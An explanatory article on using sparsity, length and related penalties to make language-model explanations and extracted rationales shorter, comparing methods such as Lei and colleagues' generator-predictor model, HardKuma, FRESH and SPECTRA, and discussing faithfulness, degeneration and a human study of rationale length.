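# Sparsity and entropy penalties for shorter, less redundant explanations from language models

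## What makes an explanation concise, redundant or faithful?

Researchers add sparsity and entropy penalties to a language model's training objective to make its explanations shorter and less repetitive. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and most current ones can give a reason along with an answer. A sparsity penalty grows with the number of items in an explanation, such as words. An entropy penalty grows as the model spreads its probability more evenly over many possible next words, so training pushes it towards more certain choices. Related penalties act on repeated phrases and on the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

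In an early use of a sparsity penalty, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*) trained a neural network to predict the ratings in beer reviews from a small selection of each review's words, penalizing it for every word selected. They assumed that people can interpret a short selection, and concentrated on making the selection good enough to predict from. That assumption needs checking, because an explanation can be short and easy to read but wrong about why the model gave its answer.

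### Three forms of explanation

A model has to label the film review "This film is horrendous, and I won't waste any more words on it" as positive or negative, and it answers "negative". The review is adapted from an example in *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of explanation datasets.

An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words or sentences, offered as the reason for the prediction. In this review, it might be the single word "horrendous". A mask records the selection as a list with one entry per word, using one for selected words and zero for the rest. The mask for this review would have thirteen entries, with a one in fourth place and zeros elsewhere. Some researchers prefer the name "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a humanlike intention behind the selection.

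A free-text explanation is a justification in the model's own words, such as "The reviewer thinks the film is too bad to write about." It can include facts that are missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example in which a model must decide whether a dog running on a track contradicts the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The useful explanation is that people don't usually have race tracks in their yards, which the model couldn't express by selecting words from the two sentences. The model may write its explanation before or after its answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the first mode "reasoning", where the explanation depends only on the input, and the second "rationalizing", where it also depends on the label.

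A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, such as "The reviewer calls the film horrendous. That is strong disapproval. Refusing to write any more fits with it. So the label is negative." It can look just like a free-text explanation, but it is there to help produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a series of intermediate steps, which let a model spend more computation on problems that need more steps. Deleting a sentence from the chain can therefore change the answer, which can't happen with an explanation written afterwards.

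### How a penalty enters training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "This film is", it might assign 0.2 to "great", 0.05 to "horrendous" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop in detail.

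Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the tokens in the training text more probable. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. As the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, supervised fine-tuning keeps this same next-token loss and changes only the text. For the film reviews, each example might hold a review, its label and an explanation that a person wrote.

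A penalty adds one more term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, P(e).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model performs its task, $P(e)$ is a penalty that grows as the explanation $e$ becomes longer, more diffuse or more repetitive, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that sees all thirteen words of the review has a task loss of 0.10, a model that sees only "horrendous" has a task loss of 0.15, and the penalty is the number of words. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the totals are 0.23 for the full text and 0.16 for the single word, so training favours the single word. With $\lambda = 0.001$, they are 0.113 and 0.151, so training favours the full text. The preference switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.004. The formula doesn't determine the right $\lambda$, so someone has to decide how much accuracy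 to give up for each word removed.

Lei and colleagues' cost function has this form, with the squared error of the predicted rating as the task loss. The extra terms can also concern properties other than brevity. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, add separately weighted terms for how well a rationale matches human highlights and for how strongly the prediction depends on it.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase a reward, which is a score for each finished output, instead of reducing a loss. The same penalty is therefore subtracted, giving reward = task score − λ × penalty, so the shorter of two correct answers scores higher.

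### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Shortness is the simplest property to measure, by counting words, tokens or steps. Redundancy requires a judgement about content. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, uses "redundancy" for information that the answer doesn't require, even if it is true, and "repetition" for steps that paraphrase earlier ones. In its broader sense, redundancy covers both.

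*Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) divides redundancy more finely into exact duplication, paraphrase, splitting one step into many tiny ones, circular reasoning, and remarks that are true but irrelevant. All of these can be logically valid, so a checker that looks only for errors can miss them. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) separates text that comes before the end of the first sentence containing the correct answer from text that comes after it. Text after that sentence is external redundancy, a failure to stop, while false starts before it count as part of the reasoning, however inefficient they are. If the chain about the film review continued with a double-check after "So the label is negative", that double-check would be external redundancy.

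Informativeness is how much an explanation tells a reader, or another model, about the answer beyond what they already had. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, make this precise by comparing an explanation with what they call a vacuous rationale, a sentence that merely joins the input to the label. Their score is

$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b),$$

where $y$ is the label, $r$ the explanation and $b$ the vacuous sentence, and where $g$ and $g'$ are two evaluation models, one trained to predict the label with the explanation and the other without it. The score is positive when the explanation adds support for the label, zero when it adds nothing, and negative when it fails to support the label. An explanation for an incorrect label can also score above zero, because the measure concerns support for the label and not whether the label is right.

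Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's answer. An invented classifier helps to keep it apart from the other properties. Suppose the classifier has picked up a crude rule and labels every review of fewer than twenty words negative, whatever the words are. Its label for the horrendous film is correct by luck. Here are four explanations it could give:

| Explanation | Short? | Free of redundancy? | Informative? | Faithful? |
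|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The review is negative." | yes | yes | no | names no cause |
| "The reviewer calls the film horrendous." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "This review is brief, because it has thirteen words. It has only thirteen words, so it is brief. Brief reviews are negative." | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Reviews under twenty words are negative." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second and fourth explanations are each six words long, so a length penalty penalises them equally. It would also favour the second, which is false about the classifier, over the third, which is true but circular. Faithfulness has to come from another part of the training.

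### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to measure them

The second explanation in the table is the one most people would accept. Plausibility is the standard term for how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility and faithfulness must be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that the model never used, which may be the worst case. They add that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer wouldn't need an explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider the explanations that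 current large language models write about their own answers highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

Two common measures, both from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), work by deleting words. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews, in which people have marked the supporting evidence. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer when it is given only the rationale. A small drop means the rationale is enough to predict from. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed from the input. A large drop is better here, because it means the rationale left out little supporting evidence.

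Suppose an ordinary sentiment model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.93 on "horrendous" alone and 0.80 on the review without that word. The sufficiency score is 0.02, which is very good. The comprehensiveness score is only 0.15, because "won't waste any more words" still suggests a bad film. When either of two phrases is enough for the prediction, a penalty on the number of words lowers comprehensiveness by favoring a rationale that leaves one of them out.

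The length-based classifier shows why one of these measures alone isn't enough. Given only the word "horrendous", it still predicts "negative" because the input has fewer than twenty words. The rationale would get a perfect sufficiency score even though the word played no part in the decision. Removing the word doesn't change the prediction either, so the comprehensiveness score is zero, which reveals the problem.

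Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, define simulatability as how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation fails if the model answers that they can't. Using new questions avoids what Hase and colleagues call leakage, where an explanation such as "The review is negative" reveals the original answer but nothing about how the model works.

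Researchers disagree somewhat about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Chen, Zhong and their co-authors treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person. They note that a printout of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) instead groups faithfulness with conciseness, as internal properties of an explanation, and treats simulatability as a measure of how useful the explanation is to someone. The most complete account of a model, such as that printout, is far too long to read, so any explanation that people can use leaves out most of the model.

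### Why shorten an explanation, and what it can cost

One reason to want concise explanations is that they can save the reader time. In the human experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), more complex explanations generally took people longer to use, and new concepts slowed them down more than additional length did. Word count is therefore only a rough guide to effort, and a penalty that leads a model to pack three ideas into one dense sentence may not save the reader any time. Concise explanations also take less computation because a model generates text token by token, so Lee and Yu count every unnecessary step in a chain of thought as wasted computation.

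People also expect explanations to be selective. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers say as much as the conversation requires and no more. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this maxim as one basis for its test questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other and finds that they choose causes that fit the question and leave out what the listener already accepts. Padding makes the relevant cause harder to find. A length penalty discourages saying too much, but it doesn't enforce the other half of Grice's maxim, which is to say enough.

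The main danger of shortening an explanation is removing a cause of the decision. If the sentiment model relied on both "horrendous" and the refusal to waste words, a rationale with only one of them is incomplete, and readers can't tell that from the rationale alone. Jacovi and Goldberg regard some loss as unavoidable because an explanation only approximates the process behind a decision, so they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that extractive rationales can also leave out how the selected words relate to each other. For example, a model might extract "good" and "ruins" from "The acting is good but the plot ruins it" and omit "but", which indicates that the criticism outweighs the praise.

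Shortening a chain of thought may harm the answer as well as the explanation. Golovneva and colleagues list a missing step as a separate type of error, in which the reasoning lacks something the correct answer requires. A penalty on token count treats that step the same as padding of the same length, so the task loss or the reward for a correct answer has to discourage the model from dropping it.

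## How does a penalty on selected words shorten a rationale?

The most direct way to shorten a rationale is to penalize the model for every word in it. Lei and colleagues used this penalty when training two neural networks together. The first, the generator, reads the whole text and produces a mask that selects words. The second, which most later papers call the predictor, predicts the label or rating from the selected words alone. The training data contain no examples of good rationales, so the generator has to learn from the predictor's error and the penalty on the selection.

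The generator gives each word a probability of selection, and the program draws a mask at random from these probabilities. In one version, the draws are independent. In another, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

### Penalties on words and on switches

For one text, the cost of a mask $z$ is

$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat{y}(z) - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

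where $y$ is the true rating, $\hat{y}(z)$ is the rating that the predictor gives after reading the selected words, and $z_t$ is the mask's entry for word $t$. The $\lambda_1$ term is the sparsity penalty, which counts selected words. The $\lambda_2$ term counts switches between selected and unselected words. Five neighbouring words in the middle of a text make two switches and five isolated words make ten, so this continuity penalty favours phrases.

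Researchers often call the word count an L0 penalty, after the mathematical name for the number of non-zero entries in a list. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the entries. The two are equal for a mask of zeros and ones, but some later methods allow fractions, which reduce a word's weight without removing it. A word with a weight of 0.3 adds 1 to the L0 penalty but only 0.3 to the L1 penalty, so a model can keep many words and still have a small L1 penalty by giving them all low weights.

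This example uses two possible masks for a ten-word beer review, "The smell was stale and the foam vanished within seconds". The review and the predictor losses are invented.

| Mask | Words | Switches | Predictor loss | Total with both λ at 0.1 | Total with both λ at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "foam vanished" | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| B: "smell", "stale", "vanished" | 3 | 6 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

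At the higher weight, training favours mask A even though its predictor loss is three times as large. At the lower weight, it favours mask B, and the switch occurs at a weight of 0.04. Mask A reads better, but it leaves out the smell.

Lei and colleagues used far smaller weights, with $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ twice as large, but these were still large enough to matter next to the task loss. Ratings ran from 0 to 1, and the best network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of about 0.009. The reviews averaged 145 words, so selecting 13% of an average review, or about 19 words, added about 0.006 to the loss when $\lambda_1$ was 0.0003. A suitable weight therefore depends on the length of the texts and the scale of the task loss, so a value that works on one dataset may not work on another. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to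 Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the method needed a fairly extensive search for good weights, which they had to repeat whenever they changed the desired length.

### Training through a random draw

Neural networks normally learn from gradients. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a tiny change would alter the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation doesn't work through a random choice between zero and one. Suppose the generator gives "stale" a selection probability of 0.60 and the draw selects it. Raising the probability to 0.61 doesn't change the mask, so the loss stays the same and the gradient through the mask is zero.

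The average loss over all possible masks does depend smoothly on the probabilities. But a ten-word text has 1,024 possible masks and a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³, so nobody can calculate that average directly. Lei and colleagues estimated its gradient with a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\text{cost}(z) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)],$$

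where $x$ is the text, $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over masks drawn from the generator. The right-hand side never differentiates the cost with respect to the mask. It needs only the cost itself, which is a number, and the gradient of the mask's probability, which is smooth. The program draws a few masks, calculates what each one costs, and adjusts the generator to make each mask less probable, with a push proportional to its cost. In the example with weights of 0.01, the push is 0.34 for mask A and 0.19 for mask B, so over many draws the generator moves towards B.

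The drawback is that training is noisy, because each mask gets a single loss and a useful word is penalized along with the useless words that happened to be drawn with it. When Jain and colleagues trained this kind of model on short film-review sentences, its F1 score (a measure of classification performance where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs that differed only in their random seed.

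Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that allows ordinary gradients. Their HardKuma distribution starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. For each word, the generator sets the curve's two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The program then draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

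$$k = \left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

The first step turns $u$ into a draw from the curve. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1. The third sets every value of $t$ below zero to exactly zero, which removes the word, and every value above one to exactly one. With $a = b = 0.5$, about 16% of draws give zero, 21% give one, and the rest fall in between and scale the word down. All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on the generator. For a fixed $u$, an in-between mask value changes smoothly with $a$ and $b$, so gradients can pass through it.

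This design also gives an exact formula for the expected number of selected words, the sum over all words of $1 - P(z_i = 0)$. Bastings and colleagues used this formula to avoid choosing λ by hand. They set a target, such as 10% of the text. During training, λ rose while the expected selection was above the target and fell while it was below. The yes-or-no version became unstable under the same scheme and in some cases selected every word.

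These methods train a new model to depend on its rationale. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) instead explains an existing model. It minimizes the number of selected inputs and uses the task loss as a constraint to limit how much the model's performance may change.

### Penalties that aim at a length

Under a plain count, removing another word always lowers the penalty, so the final length depends on where the penalty and the task loss balance. Several later methods specify a length instead. Jain and colleagues reworked Lei and colleagues' method as a baseline and penalized only the words beyond a set share of the text. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) penalized the distance from a target share in either direction, so rationales that were too short were penalized too. *An Information Bottleneck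 Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) derived a penalty from information theory, and *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) set a limit that the model can't exceed.

The following table compares these forms for a target of 20%, before any weighting. The information bottleneck row gives the average penalty per sentence when every sentence is equally likely to be selected.

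| Form | 10% selected | 20% selected | 40% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share of words | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Excess over the target | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Distance from the target | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hard budget | allowed | allowed | impossible |

An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Paranjape and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences. Their loss is

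$$\mathbb{E}_{m}[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)] + \beta \sum_j \text{KL}\big(p(m_j \mid x) \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

The first term is the predictor's loss when it receives only the sentences that the mask $m$ selects. In the second, $p(m_j \mid x)$ is the distribution that the model uses to select or drop sentence $j$, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The sparse prior, $\pi$, is the share of sentences that the researchers expect to matter, which they can take from the amount of text that human annotators highlight. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single sentence with selection probability $p$, it equals

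$$p \log \frac{p}{\pi} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$, the penalty is 1.15 for a sentence that the model selects with probability 0.9 and 0.18 for one that it selects with probability 0.01. A sentence therefore gets a high probability only if it reduces the predictor's loss by enough to offset the larger penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee a short rationale by itself. A mask that always selects everything contains no information about the particular input, so it would satisfy the first aim of the bottleneck without shortening the rationale. Paranjape and colleagues rule this out by keeping $\pi$ below 0.5.

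Guerreiro and Martins wanted to avoid random draws. One way is attention, in which a network gives each word a weight and the weights add up to one. The usual formula gives every word some weight, but an alternative called sparsemax sets the weakest weights to exactly zero, and the remaining words form the rationale. Training can use ordinary gradients, but nothing controls how many words are kept. With fusedmax, a variant that encourages neighbouring words to share the same weight, the average rationale on short film-review sentences ranged from 14% to 100% of the text across five runs.

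SPECTRA adds the missing control. It looks for the mask that maximizes

$$\sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i z_i z_{i+1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le B,$$

where $s_i$ is the generator's score for word $i$, $r_i$ is a bonus for selecting two neighbours together, and $B$ is the budget. To make the solution differentiable, Guerreiro and Martins allow fractional values of $z_i$ and subtract half the sum of their squares from the objective, which still leaves many of the values at exactly zero. The length limit no longer competes with the task loss. Under a penalty, the model can always add a word if it improves the prediction enough, and under a budget it can't.

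Jain and colleagues' own method, FRESH, also fixes the length without a penalty. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the importance of each word. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring passage, up to a set length. Finally, they train a second classifier that receives only these extracts. They train the three parts separately, so the method needs neither REINFORCE nor HardKuma.

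### What the benchmarks showed

The beer reviews were the standard test for the early methods. Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed appearance, smell or palate, and precision was the percentage of words selected for an aspect that came from sentences marked for that aspect. The rationales for appearance contained 13% or 14% of the words in the reviews, and those for smell and palate contained 7%.

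| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Any word from the right sentence counts as correct, so high precision here shows that the selected words are on the right topic, but not that they are the best evidence for the rating.

The loss in predictive performance varied much more between tasks. Bastings and colleagues ran a second test, sorting film-review sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the yes-or-no version and 47.4% for a model that read everything. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral in sentiment. Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with Lei and colleagues' method on five datasets, with both built on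 BERT, an early pre-trained language model. The F1 scores below are for the better variant of each method.

| Dataset and share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
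| Reading comprehension, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost 0.01 on full film reviews and 0.09 on single sentences, probably because the reviews averaged 728 words and repeated their verdicts many times, whereas 20% of a 17-word sentence is only three or four words. Jain and colleagues' human study supports this explanation. Participants guessed a film reviewer's verdict correctly 84% of the time from a random passage and 92% of the time from a FRESH passage of the same length. On the reading-comprehension task, they scored 65% with random passages, 69% with FRESH's and 87% with passages chosen by human annotators. They also rated FRESH's unbroken passages on that task much easier to read than its scattered words, at an average of 3.7 against 2.5 out of 5, which is some evidence in favour of the continuity penalty.

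Paranjape and colleagues found that their information bottleneck controlled length better than a penalty on the excess. On a set of yes-or-no questions with a target of 20%, masks trained with the excess penalty selected 4% of the sentences on average, and masks trained with the bottleneck selected 22%. When both methods used the same amount of text at test time, the bottleneck's task scores were 0.4 to 2.2 points higher across five datasets from ERASER, the benchmark described in the previous section. Its scores were still 0.4 to 7 points below those of a model that read the full text. Giving the model human rationales for a quarter of its training examples nearly closed this gap on two datasets, fact checking and reading comprehension, but slightly lowered the task score on the yes-or-no questions.

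SPECTRA's main advantage was stability. On hotel reviews, its F1 score stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 over five runs, while the REINFORCE model with the same length limit scored between 0.62 and 0.69. However, HardKuma's rationales for the hotel reviews agreed better with human highlights. Results also depend heavily on implementation. Jain and colleagues reported an F1 score of about 0.60 for HardKuma on film-review sentences, while Guerreiro and Martins reported 0.80 after careful tuning. Guerreiro and Martins found it critical to use HardKuma's own rule for selecting words at test time, which Jain and colleagues had replaced with a fixed length. Small differences between these methods are therefore weak evidence of which penalty is better.

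### Are these rationales faithful by construction?

Jain and colleagues call their rationales faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the extract and can't use the rest of the text, whatever it does internally. Explanations that a model writes about itself don't come with this guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the generator, which reads the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show why the generator chose a particular extract or how the predictor used it.

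*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) showed how this gap can make a rationale meaningless. If the generator can infer the label from the full text, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then get every label right from the position of the word alone. For the horrendous film of the previous section, the rationale would be "This". Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. Such a rationale is perfectly sufficient and as short as possible, but all the evidence for the label is in the words the generator left out.

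The penalties can lead training to favour this code over real evidence when both produce the same prediction. With both weights at 0.01, a single word at the edge of a text adds a penalty of only 0.02, because it makes one switch. A five-word phrase in the middle makes two switches and adds 0.07.

Yu and colleagues produced a milder case when they trained Lei and colleagues' model on descriptions of a beer's appearance and penalized rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a review that also praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of the descriptions begin with a colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% with the full text, so this code also generalized poorly.

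Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to the start of training, when the selections are close to random and the generator need not be able to identify the correct label. If the generator selects a dash in several negative reviews, the predictor may learn that a dash means "negative", and its correct predictions then train the generator to select more dashes. They found that Lei and colleagues' model produced better rationales when the predictor learned at about a fifth of the generator's speed, which gave it less time to fit the early noise.

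They also tested what happens when a code is already in place, by teaching the generator before the main training to select the first word of a review according to the label. In the most extreme setting, Lei and colleagues' model predicted palate ratings with 87.6% accuracy, but the overlap between its rationales and the human highlights had an F1 score of only 8.8 out of 100. In the mildest setting, the overlap was 43.9 but accuracy was almost the same, at 87.2%, so accuracy is almost no help in detecting the problem. Low overlap doesn't normally prove that a rationale is unfaithful, but it is stronger evidence here because the researchers planted the code themselves.

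Relying on a spurious cue is a different failure from degeneration, in which the rationale hides the evidence behind the answer. Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of each sentence in a set of film reviews. They chose the mark so that it usually matched the label in the training data, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Lei and colleagues' model included the added punctuation in its rationale for 78% of the test reviews, and its accuracy was 72%. Chang and colleagues point out that these rationales may well be faithful, because the model probably relied on the punctuation. The fault is in what the model learned, and the rationale helps to reveal it.

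### Remedies and their limits

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to check the words that the generator leaves out. They add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The generator pays an extra penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0),$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's loss, $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss and $h$ is a required margin. If the generator selects one arbitrary word as a code, all the real evidence stays in the complement, $L_c$ is low and the penalty is high. The generator can avoid the penalty only by moving the evidence into the rationale.

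They tested this on a generator that was especially prone to codes because it received a predicted label as an extra input. On the beer descriptions, its eight-word rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, almost the same as the full text. But a separate predictor trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%, so the rationales had left out most of the evidence. Complement control reduced that figure to 73.6% and lowered the main predictor's accuracy to 85.3%. Two people who read only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the leftovers from Lei and colleagues' original model. Random guessing would give about 50%, so some evidence remained outside the rationales.

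Complement control conflicts with the sparsity penalty when a text contains more evidence than fits within the length limit. When a model selected 20% of the words in questions from a technical forum, the leftover words worked almost as well as the rationale for matching similar questions (48.4 against 48.6 on a retrieval score out of 100). Yu and colleagues suggest that the questions contained too many informative words to fit in the selection, and that their training procedure may have stopped too early.

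Chang and colleagues' remedy for spurious cues, invariant rationalization, requires training data from at least two environments, or groups of examples in which the cue differs in strength. In their film reviews, the punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Two predictors receive the same rationale, and one also receives the review's environment as input. This extra input improves prediction if the rationale contains the punctuation, because the cue's reliability depends on the environment, but not if the rationale contains only genuine evidence. Training therefore penalizes the generator whenever the predictor with the extra input does better than the one without it. With this penalty, no rationale in the test data included the added punctuation, and accuracy rose from 72% to 87%.

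Complement control and invariance can conflict. Chang and colleagues note that complement control would fail on their punctuation test, because any mark left out of the rationale would help the complement predictor, so the generator would have to select them all. Invariance requires finding environments in which the cue varies. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues grouped examples by how strongly the ratings for different aspects were correlated. With 20-word rationales for appearance, the F1 score for overlap with human highlights rose from 12 to 53, while accuracy rose only from 78% to 81%.

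FRESH removes the incentive for a code by training its extractor and final classifier separately. The extractor receives no signal from the final classifier, so training can't gradually establish a convention between them. But the extractor's choices still come from a model that has read the full text, and the final classifier can learn any pattern in those choices that correlates with the label. Separate training also doesn't remove spurious cues, since a full-text classifier that relies on punctuation will score punctuation as important.

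Liu and colleagues instead tied the generator and the predictor more closely together by having them share the network that reads the text, so the predictor also benefits from what this network learns about complete reviews. In the most extreme setting of the test with the planted code, their method's overlap with human highlights was 51.0, compared with 8.8 for Lei and colleagues' model. They argue mathematically that the predictor will ignore uninformative words, but they assume a model that fits the data perfectly. The method still made some poor selections, such as choosing words about the breakfast and the friendly staff to justify a positive rating for a hotel's cleanliness.

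The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Yu, Chang, Liu and their co-authors all used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, and trained them on a few thousand to tens of thousands of reviews. When Jain and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods on BERT, which is pre-trained, the models still tended to select either the whole text or nothing. A large language model would probably make more sensible selections at the start of training, which should make accidental codes such as the dash less common. But it would also be much better at working out the label before selecting any words, which is what makes a deliberate-looking code possible.

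## How short can an explanation get before it stops informing?

The penalties described so far shorten a rationale as long as a neural network can still predict the label from it, but people may need more words than the network does. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* by showing readers rationales of five lengths and asking them to guess the label.

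### Reading a tenth of a film review

Shen and colleagues first built LimitedInk, a model that selects a set number of words, $k$, from a text of $n$ words. It makes $k$ draws, each of which puts most of its weight on one word, and a word's final weight is the largest it received in any draw. Several draws can land on the same word, so training also adds a penalty for the distance between the sorted final weights and a list of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones. A continuity penalty favours phrases, as in Lei and colleagues' method. Shen and colleagues trained five models, each for a different length from 10% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.90 using half the text, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that read the full text.

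The reader study used 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly. Crowd workers saw only the selected words, with strings of dots of random length in the gaps to hide the review's length. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. People tend to do better with more words, whatever the words are, so other workers saw randomly chosen text from the same reviews, matched for the number of words and the typical number of separate pieces. No worker saw the same review twice, since they could have pieced it together from several extracts. The study had 110 workers, who completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

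With 10% of the text, workers guessed correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. The rationales pulled ahead at greater lengths. These are the workers' F1 scores on negative reviews:

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

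The gain levelled off at about 40% of the text, more clearly for negative reviews than for positive ones, where LimitedInk's score still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40% and 50%. Most earlier experiments on the same reviews extracted 10% to 30% of the text, which looks too short for human readers.

The rationales in the 10% result were no better than random words, which is bad for an explanation, but the result doesn't establish that they were worse. Each condition received roughly 585 judgements, too few to separate 61% from 63%, and the paper's significance test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one extraction model. The model had also labelled every review in the study correctly, so the results can't show whether longer rationales help people notice its mistakes.

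Part of the difficulty may be that the text was broken up. Jain and colleagues' readers did much better with random but unbroken passages from film reviews. The two studies used different workers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why a model can manage with fewer words

Shen and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly labels a short film review as positive after selecting 20% of its words. The model bases its prediction on the adjective "life-affirming", but the review has "not" before it. Someone who reads the rationale gets the right label but will wrongly think the reviewer found the film life-affirming.

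The predictor doesn't need the "not" because it only has to pick a label. If "life-affirming" is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, the word is evidence for a positive label even when this reviewer didn't mean it as praise. A person reads the same word as a quotation and tries to work out what the reviewer thought. The predictor was also trained on many of these extracts, so it could learn what an isolated adjective usually indicates, while each worker saw only a handful.

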